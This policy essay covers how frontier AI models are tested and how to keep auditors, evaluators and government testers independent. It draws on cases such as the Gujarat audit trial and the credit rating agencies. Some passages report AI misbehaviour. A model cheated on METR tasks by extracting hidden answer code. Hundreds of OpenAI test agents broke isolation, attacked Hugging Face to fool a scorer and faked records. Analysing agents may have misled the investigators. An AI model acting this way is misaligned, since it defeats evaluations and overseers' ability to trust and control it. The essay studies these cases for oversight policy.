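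The taskforce also drew on outside expertise. Its research director, Yarin Gal, kept his post at Oxford, and by October it had 11 partner organizations, including Apollo Research, Gryphon Scientific and the ARC team that had tested GPT-4. After almost eight months, the AI Safety Institute had begun testing models before their release.

Schmidt's remark was therefore wrong as a general claim about governments. But Britain had unusual advantages, among them Google DeepMind, several strong university departments and a prime minister who cared about the subject. A government without these would find it much harder to hire thirty such people.

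### Four kinds of expertise

"Expertise" covers at least four skills, and people who have one of them often lack the others.

Testers need machine-learning engineering skills to run a model thousands of times without the equipment failing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how staff connect the model to a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and manages its work, and run it six times on every task. The runs should take about a day, but the software breaks and tasks need repair, so the process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

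Testers also need to draw out the model's full ability, which researchers call elicitation. A model may fail because the tester gave it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time, so a tester who is bad at elicitation will tend to report that a dangerous model is safe. When METR (2026) ran the same tasks on two testing systems, two of the five models scored significantly higher on one system than on the other.

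Domain knowledge lets the tester judge whether an answer would help a criminal. Some of it is secret, which is presumably one reason the taskforce put the director of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, on its advisory board. Testers who certify something to the public also need to know how to audit, which means gathering evidence that another professional could check, comparing it with a standard and taking responsibility for the conclusion.

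The table gives a rough judgment of who has what.

| | Engineering | Elicitation | Domain knowledge | Audit method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firms | Can hire it | Little | Can buy some of it | Strong |
| Evaluation groups such as METR | Strong | Strong | Strong in software, uneven elsewhere | Little |
| University researchers | Strong, but often short of computing power | Depends on access | Strong in unclassified science | Little |
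| Government institutes | Strong in Britain | Strong in Britain | Includes classified knowledge | Little so far |

Accounting firms can gain domain knowledge by buying consultancies, as Deloitte did when it acquired Gryphon Scientific. Developers have more engineers than any outside tester and know their own models best, so outsiders often depend on their help to elicit a model's full capabilities.

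### The British test of Mythos Preview

The British institute's best-known test of 2026 required the first three skills together. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, and the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports how well the model could attack computer systems.

The institute began with exercises in which a model has to find a weakness in a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. Before April 2025 no model could complete the expert-level exercises, and Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them. But each exercise tests a skill in isolation, and a real attacker has to combine many steps. So the institute built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. It estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours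 to complete the attack.

Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Nobody was defending the simulated network, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. Testers had also told it to attack and given it a way in. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself, and said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed to finish another simulation, which involved industrial equipment, but it got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

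Weeks later the AI Security Institute tested a newer version of the same model, which finished the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial simulation in three of ten. A model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, at 95% confidence, so luck could explain the rise from three to six on the 32-step attack. But the old version had failed to finish the industrial simulation, which suggests the new one really had improved. A government that tests an early version may therefore underestimate the model that customers get, as ARC's testers probably did with GPT-4.

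The token budget shows why elicitation matters. Models were still completing more steps as the budget approached 100 million tokens, so a tester who had stopped at 10 million would have reported weaker attack capabilities. Because the institute expected models to keep improving beyond 100 million, even its own figures are better read as a minimum.

These tests are a fairly good answer to the claim about hiring, but the evidence on invention is more mixed. In January 2026 METR, one of the leading private evaluators, replaced the testing software it had built for itself in 2023 with Inspect, a free program that the British government's institute developed. Hadfield and Clark could fairly reply that Inspect only helps people run tests, and that they had in mind something more ambitious, such as systems that continuously monitor a bank's transactions or a chatbot's answers. But running good tests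 is most of what an evaluator does.

### Why METR ran out of hard tasks

METR measures a model by its "50% time horizon". Human experts attempt a set of tasks, mostly in programming, and METR records how long they take. It then fits a curve that predicts how likely the model is to complete a task of a given length. In simplified form, if *t* is the time a human needs, the probability of success is

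*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

where *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is exactly one half. A horizon of two hours thus means that METR expects the model to succeed half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. It does not mean that the model works for two hours.

To estimate a model's time horizon, *h*, METR needs tasks that the model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. If a model completes nearly everything, horizons of 20 hours and 200 hours fit the results almost equally well.

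In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection to 228 tasks and raised the number that would take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had timed humans on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. The Decoder reports that only five tasks in the collection would take a person 16 hours or more. In May METR added Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

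Cheating also makes a model's abilities harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding the runs in which the model cheated gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work at the upper end.

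METR did not regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement. It still judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. METR is one of the most experienced outside evaluators, but it had to rely on the developer's figures because its own test could not measure the model reliably.

In November METR released a new version with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". METR also asked models to design new evaluations, but its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review.

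People therefore still have to write the tests, and long tests are slow to make. Having three experts each attempt 30 tasks that take 40 hours would require 3,600 hours of skilled work, which METR would have to find and pay for before it tested any model. A state laboratory or an accounting firm would have to do the same. The British institute expects its own simulations to stop distinguishing the best models unless it adds defenders to them.

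### Six days at OpenAI

Testers also need expertise after something goes wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran copies of them as agents, which take many actions on their own, and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked in order to fool it.

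OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both nonprofits. They describe the work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI had planned a two-day visit to its premises but invited them back twice, so they had six days in all. They received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files.

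Many of the transcripts were several million tokens long. Even if each were only one million, a person reading at an ordinary pace would need more than thirty working years to read them all. The investigators therefore had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI.

The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only part of it. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to accept the attackers' view of events. In one case an attacker used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had also accounted for about 5% of the attackers, so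 the investigators could not rule out that it was misleading them. Greenblatt later wrote, Mother Jones reports, that the agents' work was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

The investigators defend their use of AI by saying they could not have done the work in six days without it. They checked some things more carefully. To find out whether OpenAI had given them most of the relevant material, they traced 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the activity on the message board. They also found that about 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had faked, mostly as small experiments. Accountants also have to check whether records are genuine, but they would probably not have known how to look for faked ones here.

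More time would have helped, as The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months. METR did get about eleven weeks inside Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, to study whether AI was speeding up the company's research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful.

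That assessment does include a good example of what outsiders add. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees guessed that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR was better at judging how reliable the answers were, even though the employees knew the model better.

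### The auditors Illinois needs

Illinois will soon need people who have both this knowledge and auditing skills. Governor Pritzker signed the state's audit law on July 6, and yearly audits of whether developers follow their own safety plans start in 2028. The law calls for competence, including experience with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, but there is no license or register, so auditors will have no official way to prove they are competent.

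James and Chase Malackowski, writing in The Korea Times, argue that the law assumes a profession that does not exist yet. Large accounting firms know how to check an organization against a written set of controls, the form of audit the law requires. The Malackowskis think these firms can hire technical staff but will struggle to fit what those people know into a method that meets auditing standards. Evaluation groups understand and test the models but do not attest to a company's compliance. The Malackowskis run a company that sells AI assurance, so they gain if lawmakers accept that a new profession is needed, but their description of the two groups is hard to dispute.

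If a developer's safety plan promises to test every new model's ability to attack computer networks before release, an accounting firm could confirm that the test took place before the launch and that the right manager signed the result. It might not notice that the developer had stopped each attempt at 10 million tokens, when the model would have got much further with a larger budget. METR or the British institute would spot that quickly, but they have much less practice at other parts of an audit, such as documenting evidence so that a stranger can reproduce it or signing a formal opinion that a court may later examine.

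The obvious remedy is a joint team, in which an accounting firm signs the report and an evaluation group examines the tests. This would probably work for a plan with clear promises, but less well for a vague one, because the two groups would have to agree on what "adequate" testing means, and neither profession has a settled answer. Developers seem to value technical skill most. When OpenAI named four outside assessors in November 2026, it chose the AI research groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

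### Matching the tester to the test

If no institution has every skill, it makes sense to divide the work by the kind of test. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do so. Robert Trager co-directs an AI governance program at Oxford, and the group included people from Apollo Research and the British institute, both candidates for the work. The paper covers only who should develop a test, not who should run it or judge the result.

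"Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?" distinguishes four ways to build a test. A government institute can build it alone, build it with contractors or pay others to build it independently, or the model's developer can build it. Some of the paper's criteria for choosing among these concern the risk: how rare the necessary expertise is, whether the work needs classified information, how soon the test is needed and how much it matters to prevent the harm. Others concern the method: how much model access the work requires, what it costs, what technical skill it takes and how easily someone else could verify that the test works.

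Officials applying the criteria should first ask who can build the test. Among those candidates, they should look for the fastest one that is independent enough for the seriousness of the risk. If a capable candidate's interests differ from the public's, as a developer's do, officials should ask whether they would notice if that candidate built a bad test. Thurnherr and colleagues work through three examples.

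| Test | What it requires | Who should develop it |
|---|---|---|
| Can a model give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons? | Rare skills, possibly classified information, deep access to the model | Government institutes |
| Can a model help someone make such a weapon from unclassified information? | Rare skills in biology, no secrets, little access | Outside groups with public funding; perhaps developers too, if others can verify their tests |
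| Can a model help with cyberattacks, as tested from the outside? | Skills found both inside and outside government, few secrets, little access | The same |

Much of the testing for biological risk checks things like whether a model can help a novice fix a failed laboratory procedure, and the people who develop such tests do not need a security clearance. The argument that governments should do the testing because they have secret knowledge is often exaggerated, and is strong only for a fairly small group of tests.

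The recommendation on cyberattacks fits later events less well, since the British institute built its own simulated networks and used them effectively. Thurnherr and colleagues do allow for differences between countries, suggesting that institutes in countries with frontier developers might build the most critical tests and run them for institutes elsewhere. But they worry about relying on one public body, because governments cut budgets and a single institute could become a "single point of failure". A government that can afford its own testers therefore still has a reason to pay outside groups to build some of the tests. It also has a reason to pay them for hard tasks, which METR has found are slow to produce and quickly used up.

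## What threatens each tester's independence?

Skilled testers are of little use to the public if they have a reason to soften their results. A tester is captured when it serves the interests of the companies it tests, or of the politicians it answers to, instead of the public's, and this seldom takes a bribe. Suppose a public body allows a chatbot to give voters a wrong polling address in at most 1% of answers, and a tester counts 12 wrong addresses in 1,000 answers. Three of the 12 were correct until the polling places moved last month. The chatbot fails if the tester counts those three, but passes with nine if the tester blames them on outdated election listings. Either decision is defensible, but a tester who would lose money, access or a job by failing the chatbot will probably lean towards passing it, perhaps without noticing.

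### Auditors who want to be rehired

When a developer chooses its own auditor, the auditor is under pressure to please the developer to win next year's contract. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California Assembly member who worked on the state's auditor laws, says evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in" (Jefferson Public Radio, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026). California forbids fees that depend on the audit's result, but a developer can still hire a different auditor the following year.

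A rough inequality shows when leniency pays. Let *V* be the value of a client's future business and *d* the amount by which a harsh report lowers the chance of getting it. Let *q* be the chance that someone exposes a false pass, and *L* what the auditor then loses. Leniency pays when

*d* × *V* > *q* × *L*

If future work for a developer is worth $5 million to an auditor, and a harsh report cuts the chance of getting it from 90% to 50%, that report costs the auditor $2 million on average. If one false pass in twenty is exposed, and exposure costs the auditor $10 million, a false pass costs only $500,000 on average. Many auditors would report honestly anyway, but under these conditions the ones who don't would earn more. Reformers can take the choice of auditor away from the company, so that a harsh report does less to reduce the auditor's chance of future work, or they can make false passes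 more likely to be exposed and increase the auditor's losses when they are.

### A trial with 473 factories

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year randomized trial that included both kinds of reform in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, a court had required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit by a certified private firm, which was supposed to measure their water and air pollution on three visits. The factory chose and paid the firm.

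The scheme had formal safeguards. The state recertified audit teams every two years, a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the state could decertify firms that filed false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Evidently many auditors were not taking all the measurements.

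The trial covered all 473 eligible factories in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. The researchers randomly put about half of them under new rules.

| | Old rules (240 factories) | New rules (233 factories) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor? | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid? | The factory, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool, a fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year |
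| Who re-checked the readings? | Nobody, until a survey at the end | Engineering colleges, which repeated 20% of readings unannounced |
| Did accuracy affect pay? | No | Yes, in the second year, from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |
| False passes | 28.8% of readings | About 5.4% of readings |
| Average emissions afterwards | Baseline | 0.21 standard deviations lower |

To count false passes, the researchers compared auditors' readings with the colleges' readings at the same factories. The readings for airborne particles under the old rules were especially suspicious. Auditors reported 93% of factories within the legal limit, and 73% between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, while the colleges found 59% of factories over it. Auditors had apparently been making up numbers low enough to pass and ordinary enough not to attract attention.

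Across all pollutants, the new rules cut false passes by 23.4 percentage points, or 81%. The new rules probably did not just attract more honest firms, because some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once (15 of the 34 in the second year), and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules. The Gujarat auditors could be impartial, at least when honesty was in their interest, although some psychologists have argued that auditors deeply involved with a client cannot be impartial even if they try.

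The factories also became cleaner, presumably because they expected the regulator to get accurate reports. About six months after the last audits, average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules than under the old ones. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the small fall in air pollution was not statistically significant. A few very dirty factories under the old rules inflated the overall estimate, which falls to 0.11 after capping the most extreme 1% of readings. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose.

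The dirtiest factories were the ones that cleaned up, probably because they had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator issued a closure warning or cut off the electricity over 70% of the time when a factory exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but less than 10% of the time when it exceeded the limit by less than 50%.

The trial introduced its changes as a package, so the researchers could not tell how much each contributed. They suspect the changes depend on one another, because factories that choose their auditors would still look for lenient ones even if a pool paid the fees, and auditors whom nobody re-checks could take a higher fee and keep inventing numbers. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but that comparison was not randomized. The trial also lasted only two years, and the colleges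 doing the re-checks might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

### From factories to a handful of developers

The finding about auditors probably applies to AI too, because evaluators also have to earn a living. A public body could assign auditors to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as easily as the researchers assigned them to textile plants, which would reduce *d* to nearly zero.

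Re-checking would be harder to copy for language models. Two competent teams that sample the same chimney within a couple of weeks should get similar numbers, but two competent teams testing the same model may not, because scores can depend on the testing software, as METR found. An auditor that looks lenient may just have used a worse setup. Re-checks would work well for errors that anyone can count, such as wrong polling places, and fairly well if the first auditor hands over its software so that others can repeat the test. They would work badly for judgments about whether a model's advice would help someone build a weapon.

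The small number of developers and auditors also threatens independence. Between 34 and 42 audit firms worked in the trial each year. With five frontier developers and perhaps as many capable auditors, the same people would meet every few years even if an official assigned the pairs by lot, so they would come to know each other and have reasons to stay on good terms. Duflo and colleagues also suggest assignments longer than a year where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business. That probably applies to frontier developers, but it would give auditor and client more time to become friends. Having only five developers does make re-checks easier, because a government could afford to re-check all five audits each year instead of one.

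The largest difference between the Gujarat trial and AI testing is what can follow an honest report. Gujarat's regulator could close a factory, and the factories that cleaned up were those it was most likely to close. The British and American testing bodies cannot penalize a developer, so a truthful report about a dangerous model might lead to nothing. The trial is good evidence that public assignment and central payment of auditors would make audits of AI developers more honest. It is much weaker evidence that models would become safer, except where someone can impose a penalty, as the European Commission can.

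### The rating agencies and the Boeing 737 MAX

Hadfield and Clark, who propose letting companies choose their private regulators, acknowledge that a regulator might help its clients cheat on the government's goals. They give two examples of delegated oversight that failed.

Before 2008, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid credit rating agencies to grade them. In his essay *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, policy researcher Keller Scholl recounts that if an agency's analyst thought a bundle did not deserve AAA, the highest grade, the bank could take it to a more compliant agency. Scholl points out that the agencies had government certification, just as licensed AI auditors would. An agency that refused to give the grade a bank wanted lost market share immediately, while the penalty for a careless grade came about a decade later and never threatened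 a firm's survival.

Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite support this account. In one, a rating agency's monitoring team judged loan bundles more accurately than the more commercial team that rated them, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. The other compared an agency paid by issuers of securities with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

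Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. Hadfield and Clark blame the FAA's badly underfunded oversight, which government inspectors had reported repeatedly before the crashes. Boeing could not choose a more lenient certifier, because the FAA was the only one. The FAA had full legal power to refuse the aircraft, but it lacked the resources to check what Boeing's employees told it.

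Hadfield and Clark conclude that oversight needs stable funding that covers its real cost. They say their scheme would help because developers would pay part of that cost through fees to their private regulators. But those fees would pay for checking the developers, and the government would still have to fund checks on the private regulators, the kind of work that was underfunded at the FAA.

### Three remedies and very few clients

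Hadfield and Clark rely on three protections against the capture of private regulators. Governments would measure each regulator's results, they could revoke its license, and rival regulators would have a commercial reason to expose one that cheats. All three protections become weaker when there are only a few developers.

Officials can still judge developers by results, for example by counting one chatbot's wrong addresses, however many chatbots there are. Judging an auditor this way is much harder. If an auditor has a single client and that client's chatbot makes more mistakes than a rival's, officials cannot tell whether the auditor is lax or the model is worse. In Gujarat, the researchers could compare the same audit firm across many factories. Five developers are too few for such a comparison, and for rare disasters there may be no results to compare.

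The threat of revoking a license works only if auditors believe the government would do it. Scholl writes that governments deliberately avoided destroying large accounting firms because they feared leaving too few. The accountants of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of only $745,000. Arthur Andersen, the accountant of the energy company Enron, lost its customers after Enron's fraud, so customers can sometimes punish a firm when officials are reluctant to. But with only three licensed auditors, revoking one license would leave that firm's clients without the auditor the law requires. Officials would do better with penalties they are willing to use, such as fines, conditions on a license or a ban on particular staff.

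Rivals are the least promising of the three. An auditor rarely sees a competitor's working papers, and a developer is unlikely to hire an auditor that has publicly accused another of going easy on a client. An auditor can risk annoying a few clients in a market of a thousand, but not in a market of five. Elon Musk suggested in September 2026 that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. According to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), some people think competition between them makes this unlikely. Rival developers would look for faults, but they would also have reasons to exaggerate them and to learn each other's secrets.

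A better way to use rivalry is to have several testers examine the same model. In September 2026 more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking developers to do this, Jefferson Public Radio reports. They wanted each group to get the same access as the company's own safety staff, keep full editorial control and disclose its conflicts of interest. A lenient report would then appear alongside a stricter one, and readers could ask why they differed. But this would only happen if developers agreed to it or a law required it.

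Scholl raises a problem with combining the Gujarat reforms and a regulatory market. Random assignment stops auditors from competing for clients, and that competition is supposed to make them invent better tests. This is serious for the full scheme, but less so than it first appears, because the Gujarat auditors competed on accuracy instead. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. A similar bonus for AI testers would be easy to run for tests with verifiable answers. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, even Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification organizations, leaves open whether to have a competitive market or a single organization.

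A market with few auditors does have the advantage that reputation counts for more, as Duflo and colleagues note. A developer that wants the public to believe an audit has some reason to hire a respected auditor. But Duflo and colleagues add that recent American history suggests reputation is not enough without government oversight, even in very concentrated markets, of which credit rating is the obvious example.

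### Grants, access and friends

Outside researchers have no client to please, but they need money, models and computing power. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) writes that private companies own nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, and that academics depend on corporate partnerships for it, which shapes the questions they ask. This influence is difficult to detect because, unlike a biased audit, a study that a university group decided not to propose leaves no report for anyone to check.

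Outside evaluators also depend on people inside the companies to tell them where to look. OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026 for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalizing contracts with outside safety assessors. These statements don't show who is right, but if Balesni is correct that his former colleagues are now afraid to speak to third parties, evaluators will learn less even if they keep all their formal access.

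Personal ties became a public controversy that autumn. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company and proposed METR for the role. Curi reports that critics then scrutinized METR's people and donors. One METR employee, who was among the lead outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face, is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety expert who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Another had just arrived from Anthropic. Christiano had run the research center where METR began, and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind.

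Critics also pointed to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that looks for the most useful ways to spend money and has spent a lot on AI risk. According to Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR*, METR's donors include groups close to the movement, such as Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and foundations with no particular connection to it, such as Packard and Pew. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the Trump administration on technology, publicly questioned METR's links to people and investors connected with Anthropic (El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*).

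METR says it takes no money from frontier developers, and Xataka reports that METR also refuses donations from their employees. A spokesperson said that Christiano joined the OpenAI board after the Hugging Face investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at the leading companies are well suited to testing their models.

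These replies are valid but incomplete. The date resolves the complaint about the Hugging Face report, but not the question of what METR should do the next time it tests an OpenAI model. The simplest answer is a published rule on who must stand aside. METR refuses the companies' money but still relies on them for access and free computing, so it isn't independent of them. It raised $71 million in donations in six months of 2026, so no developer could leave it short of money, but any of them could stop giving it access.

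Critics make two accusations against METR, which call for different remedies. The first is that it is too close to the companies and will go easy on them. Its record gives little support to this, since it has published embarrassing findings about OpenAI, including a model's cheating and the Hugging Face attack. The second, that its staff and donors share a view of which dangers matter most, seems more plausible. A group that worries about AI escaping human control will write tests for that, and it may never check whether a chatbot sends voters to the right polling place. Funding evaluators with other concerns as well would address this and make it harder for any one group to decide what counts as dangerous.

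METR's president, Chris Painter, says the organization is accountable to "the public and the public's well-being" (Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*), but the public cannot replace METR's leaders. Some of METR's critics favor an even less independent arrangement. A White House official told Curi that the companies have the most expertise, and the administration favored letting the industry find ways to police itself.

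### A government center without a director

Government testers do not need developers' fees, but ministers and presidents set their budgets, choose their leaders and give them orders. The clearest case of political control in 2026 was CAISSI, the American testing center. On November 8 the Associated Press reported that officials had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office, although the center is an independent division of the Commerce Department. Its sources were two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect their former colleagues.

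The center also had no permanent head. The director hired in April was out within days, and the replacement resigned after a few months. Since then, the head of NIST, its parent institute, had been filling in. The center stopped publishing its reports on leading models in the summer, and by August members of Congress were asking why. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center.

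Critics told the news agency that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The second view has some basis, because the center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. However, being closer to the president could also let officials reduce the center's prominence.

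The article gives no example of anyone changing a test result. But a center that works under informal orders, has a stand-in leader and publishes nothing cannot show that nobody has altered its results. The halt to publication matters most. If the center published its methods and results on a fixed schedule, outsiders would notice a missing report, and staff could point to the schedule when asked to hold back a finding. Congress could require this by law and let the center leave out classified details.

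Developers can also influence the center more gently, through its budget. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. Developers may well want a competent government tester, since its approval would reassure customers. But if the companies it tests are its most useful advocates before Congress, the center has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

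Job moves create a similar temptation. Britain's institute recruited from OpenAI and other developers because their staff had the knowledge it needed, and these recruits can return to industry at a much higher salary. An official who hopes for such a job may avoid offending a future employer. But a developer may prefer to hire the tester who found the most faults, which would make ambitious officials stricter. There is not yet enough evidence about AI testers to say which effect is larger. A waiting period before officials can join a company they have tested would limit the harm but make recruiting harder.

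### Would insurers make better referees?

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, in AI Frontiers, criticizes the FRONTIER Act, which would typically let developers choose and pay their certifiers. The essay proposes that the law instead require developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers would lose their own money if they misjudged a model's risk.

An auditor that passes a dangerous model keeps its fee while other people bear the harm, but an insurer that underestimates the danger has to pay the claims. Insurers might still compete for a developer's business by being lenient, but the most lenient one would have the worst losses. According to a post on the Institute for Law & AI's blog, insurers also want to lower risks because they can then charge less and win customers, and because preventing accidents after selling a policy saves them money. Car insurers, for example,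 offer safety training and monitor how people drive. Some of the work on this idea comes from people with an interest in it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) is by a researcher with an address at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, although the company did not fund the research.

The best objection is that an insurer cannot lose more than it has. Suppose an insurer has $2 billion in capital and covers a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the insurer's expected loss is at most $2 million, because it would go bankrupt after paying $2 billion. It therefore has little reason to spend more than $2 million a year on preventing the disaster. The incentive is weakest for the catastrophes that frontier testing exists to prevent. The insurer AIG set a precedent in the 2008 crisis,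 when the US government had to rescue it after one of its units sold guarantees on the same kinds of loan bundles that the rating agencies had overrated.

Insurers seem worried about AI flaws that cause many losses at once. AIG, WR Berkley and Great American have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard business policies, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said carriers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from one company. But they cannot price the risk that a flaw in a widely used model leads to thousands of simultaneous claims, because insurance depends on losses being mostly independent.

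Having few clients makes this worse. The forum post *investigating an insurance for ai startup* gives an example in which an insurer collects £100 per policy and each client has a 10% chance of a £600 claim. With no reserves, the insurer goes bankrupt after one claim if it has five clients, two if it has ten and 17 if it has 100. The probability of bankruptcy is about 41% with five clients, 26% with ten and 2% with 100. (The post gives 0.2% for 100 clients because it starts counting at 20 claims.) Real insurers hold reserves and share risks with other insurers, and a government could guarantee losses above a limit. But taxpayers would then carry the catastrophic risk, and the insurer would have no more capital at stake in it than before.

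Insurers would also need to find out how risky a model is. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls their inability to do this the industry's most fundamental failure. Insurers cannot see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify such things, so its insurers priced the risk without doing much to reduce it. Some insurers would rather not know about a client's weaknesses, because an insurer that discovers one and does nothing can face a negligence claim, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*. Clients also resist sharing data that the insurer might use against them in a dispute.

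An insurer would therefore have to hire testers or require developers to hire them. This would still be an improvement for ordinary losses, because the insurer that pays the claims wants accurate results and a developer may not. It would do little about harms for which people can't easily claim compensation. If a chatbot gives a voter an invented polling address and the voter loses the chance to vote, courts rarely award damages, so insurers would have little reason to pay for tests that count such errors.

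## How much testing is needed, and who should pay?

An insurer, ministry or nonprofit that wants to know how risky a frontier model is has to decide how much testing to buy. Supporters of private auditors and supporters of state testers both base their arguments on scale, but reach opposite conclusions because they count different things.

### Many products, few models

Hadfield and Clark count the companies that build or use AI in a given field. In their scheme, five or ten private regulators would oversee a thousand companies, so each would have 100 to 200 clients. Stein and colleagues count only the companies that build the most advanced models. There are so few of these companies that a public body could examine them all itself, even if it worked less efficiently than private firms.

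The two arguments are compatible. Suppose 1,000 organizations put voter-information assistants on their websites, all built on models from six developers. Whether an assistant invents a polling place depends partly on the model and partly on how the organization set it up, such as whether it connected the model to the official listings. Somebody would have to test all 1,000 assistants, but the tests are cheap and repetitive and involve few secrets, so a private market could handle them well. A model's ability to help someone make a pathogen depends mostly on the model, so only the six developers need examining. Stein and colleagues leave products out of their analysis, so their case for a state tester applies only to the models.

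Private auditors also have too few clients because there are so few developers, as Hadfield and Clark concede. If an auditor needs three clients to stay in business, six developers can support only two auditors, and an auditor that offends one developer risks a third of its income. Auditors could work mainly for product companies and occasionally for developers, but checking whether a product gives correct polling addresses would not prepare them well to test whether a model can help make a bioweapon.

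### What the concentration index implies

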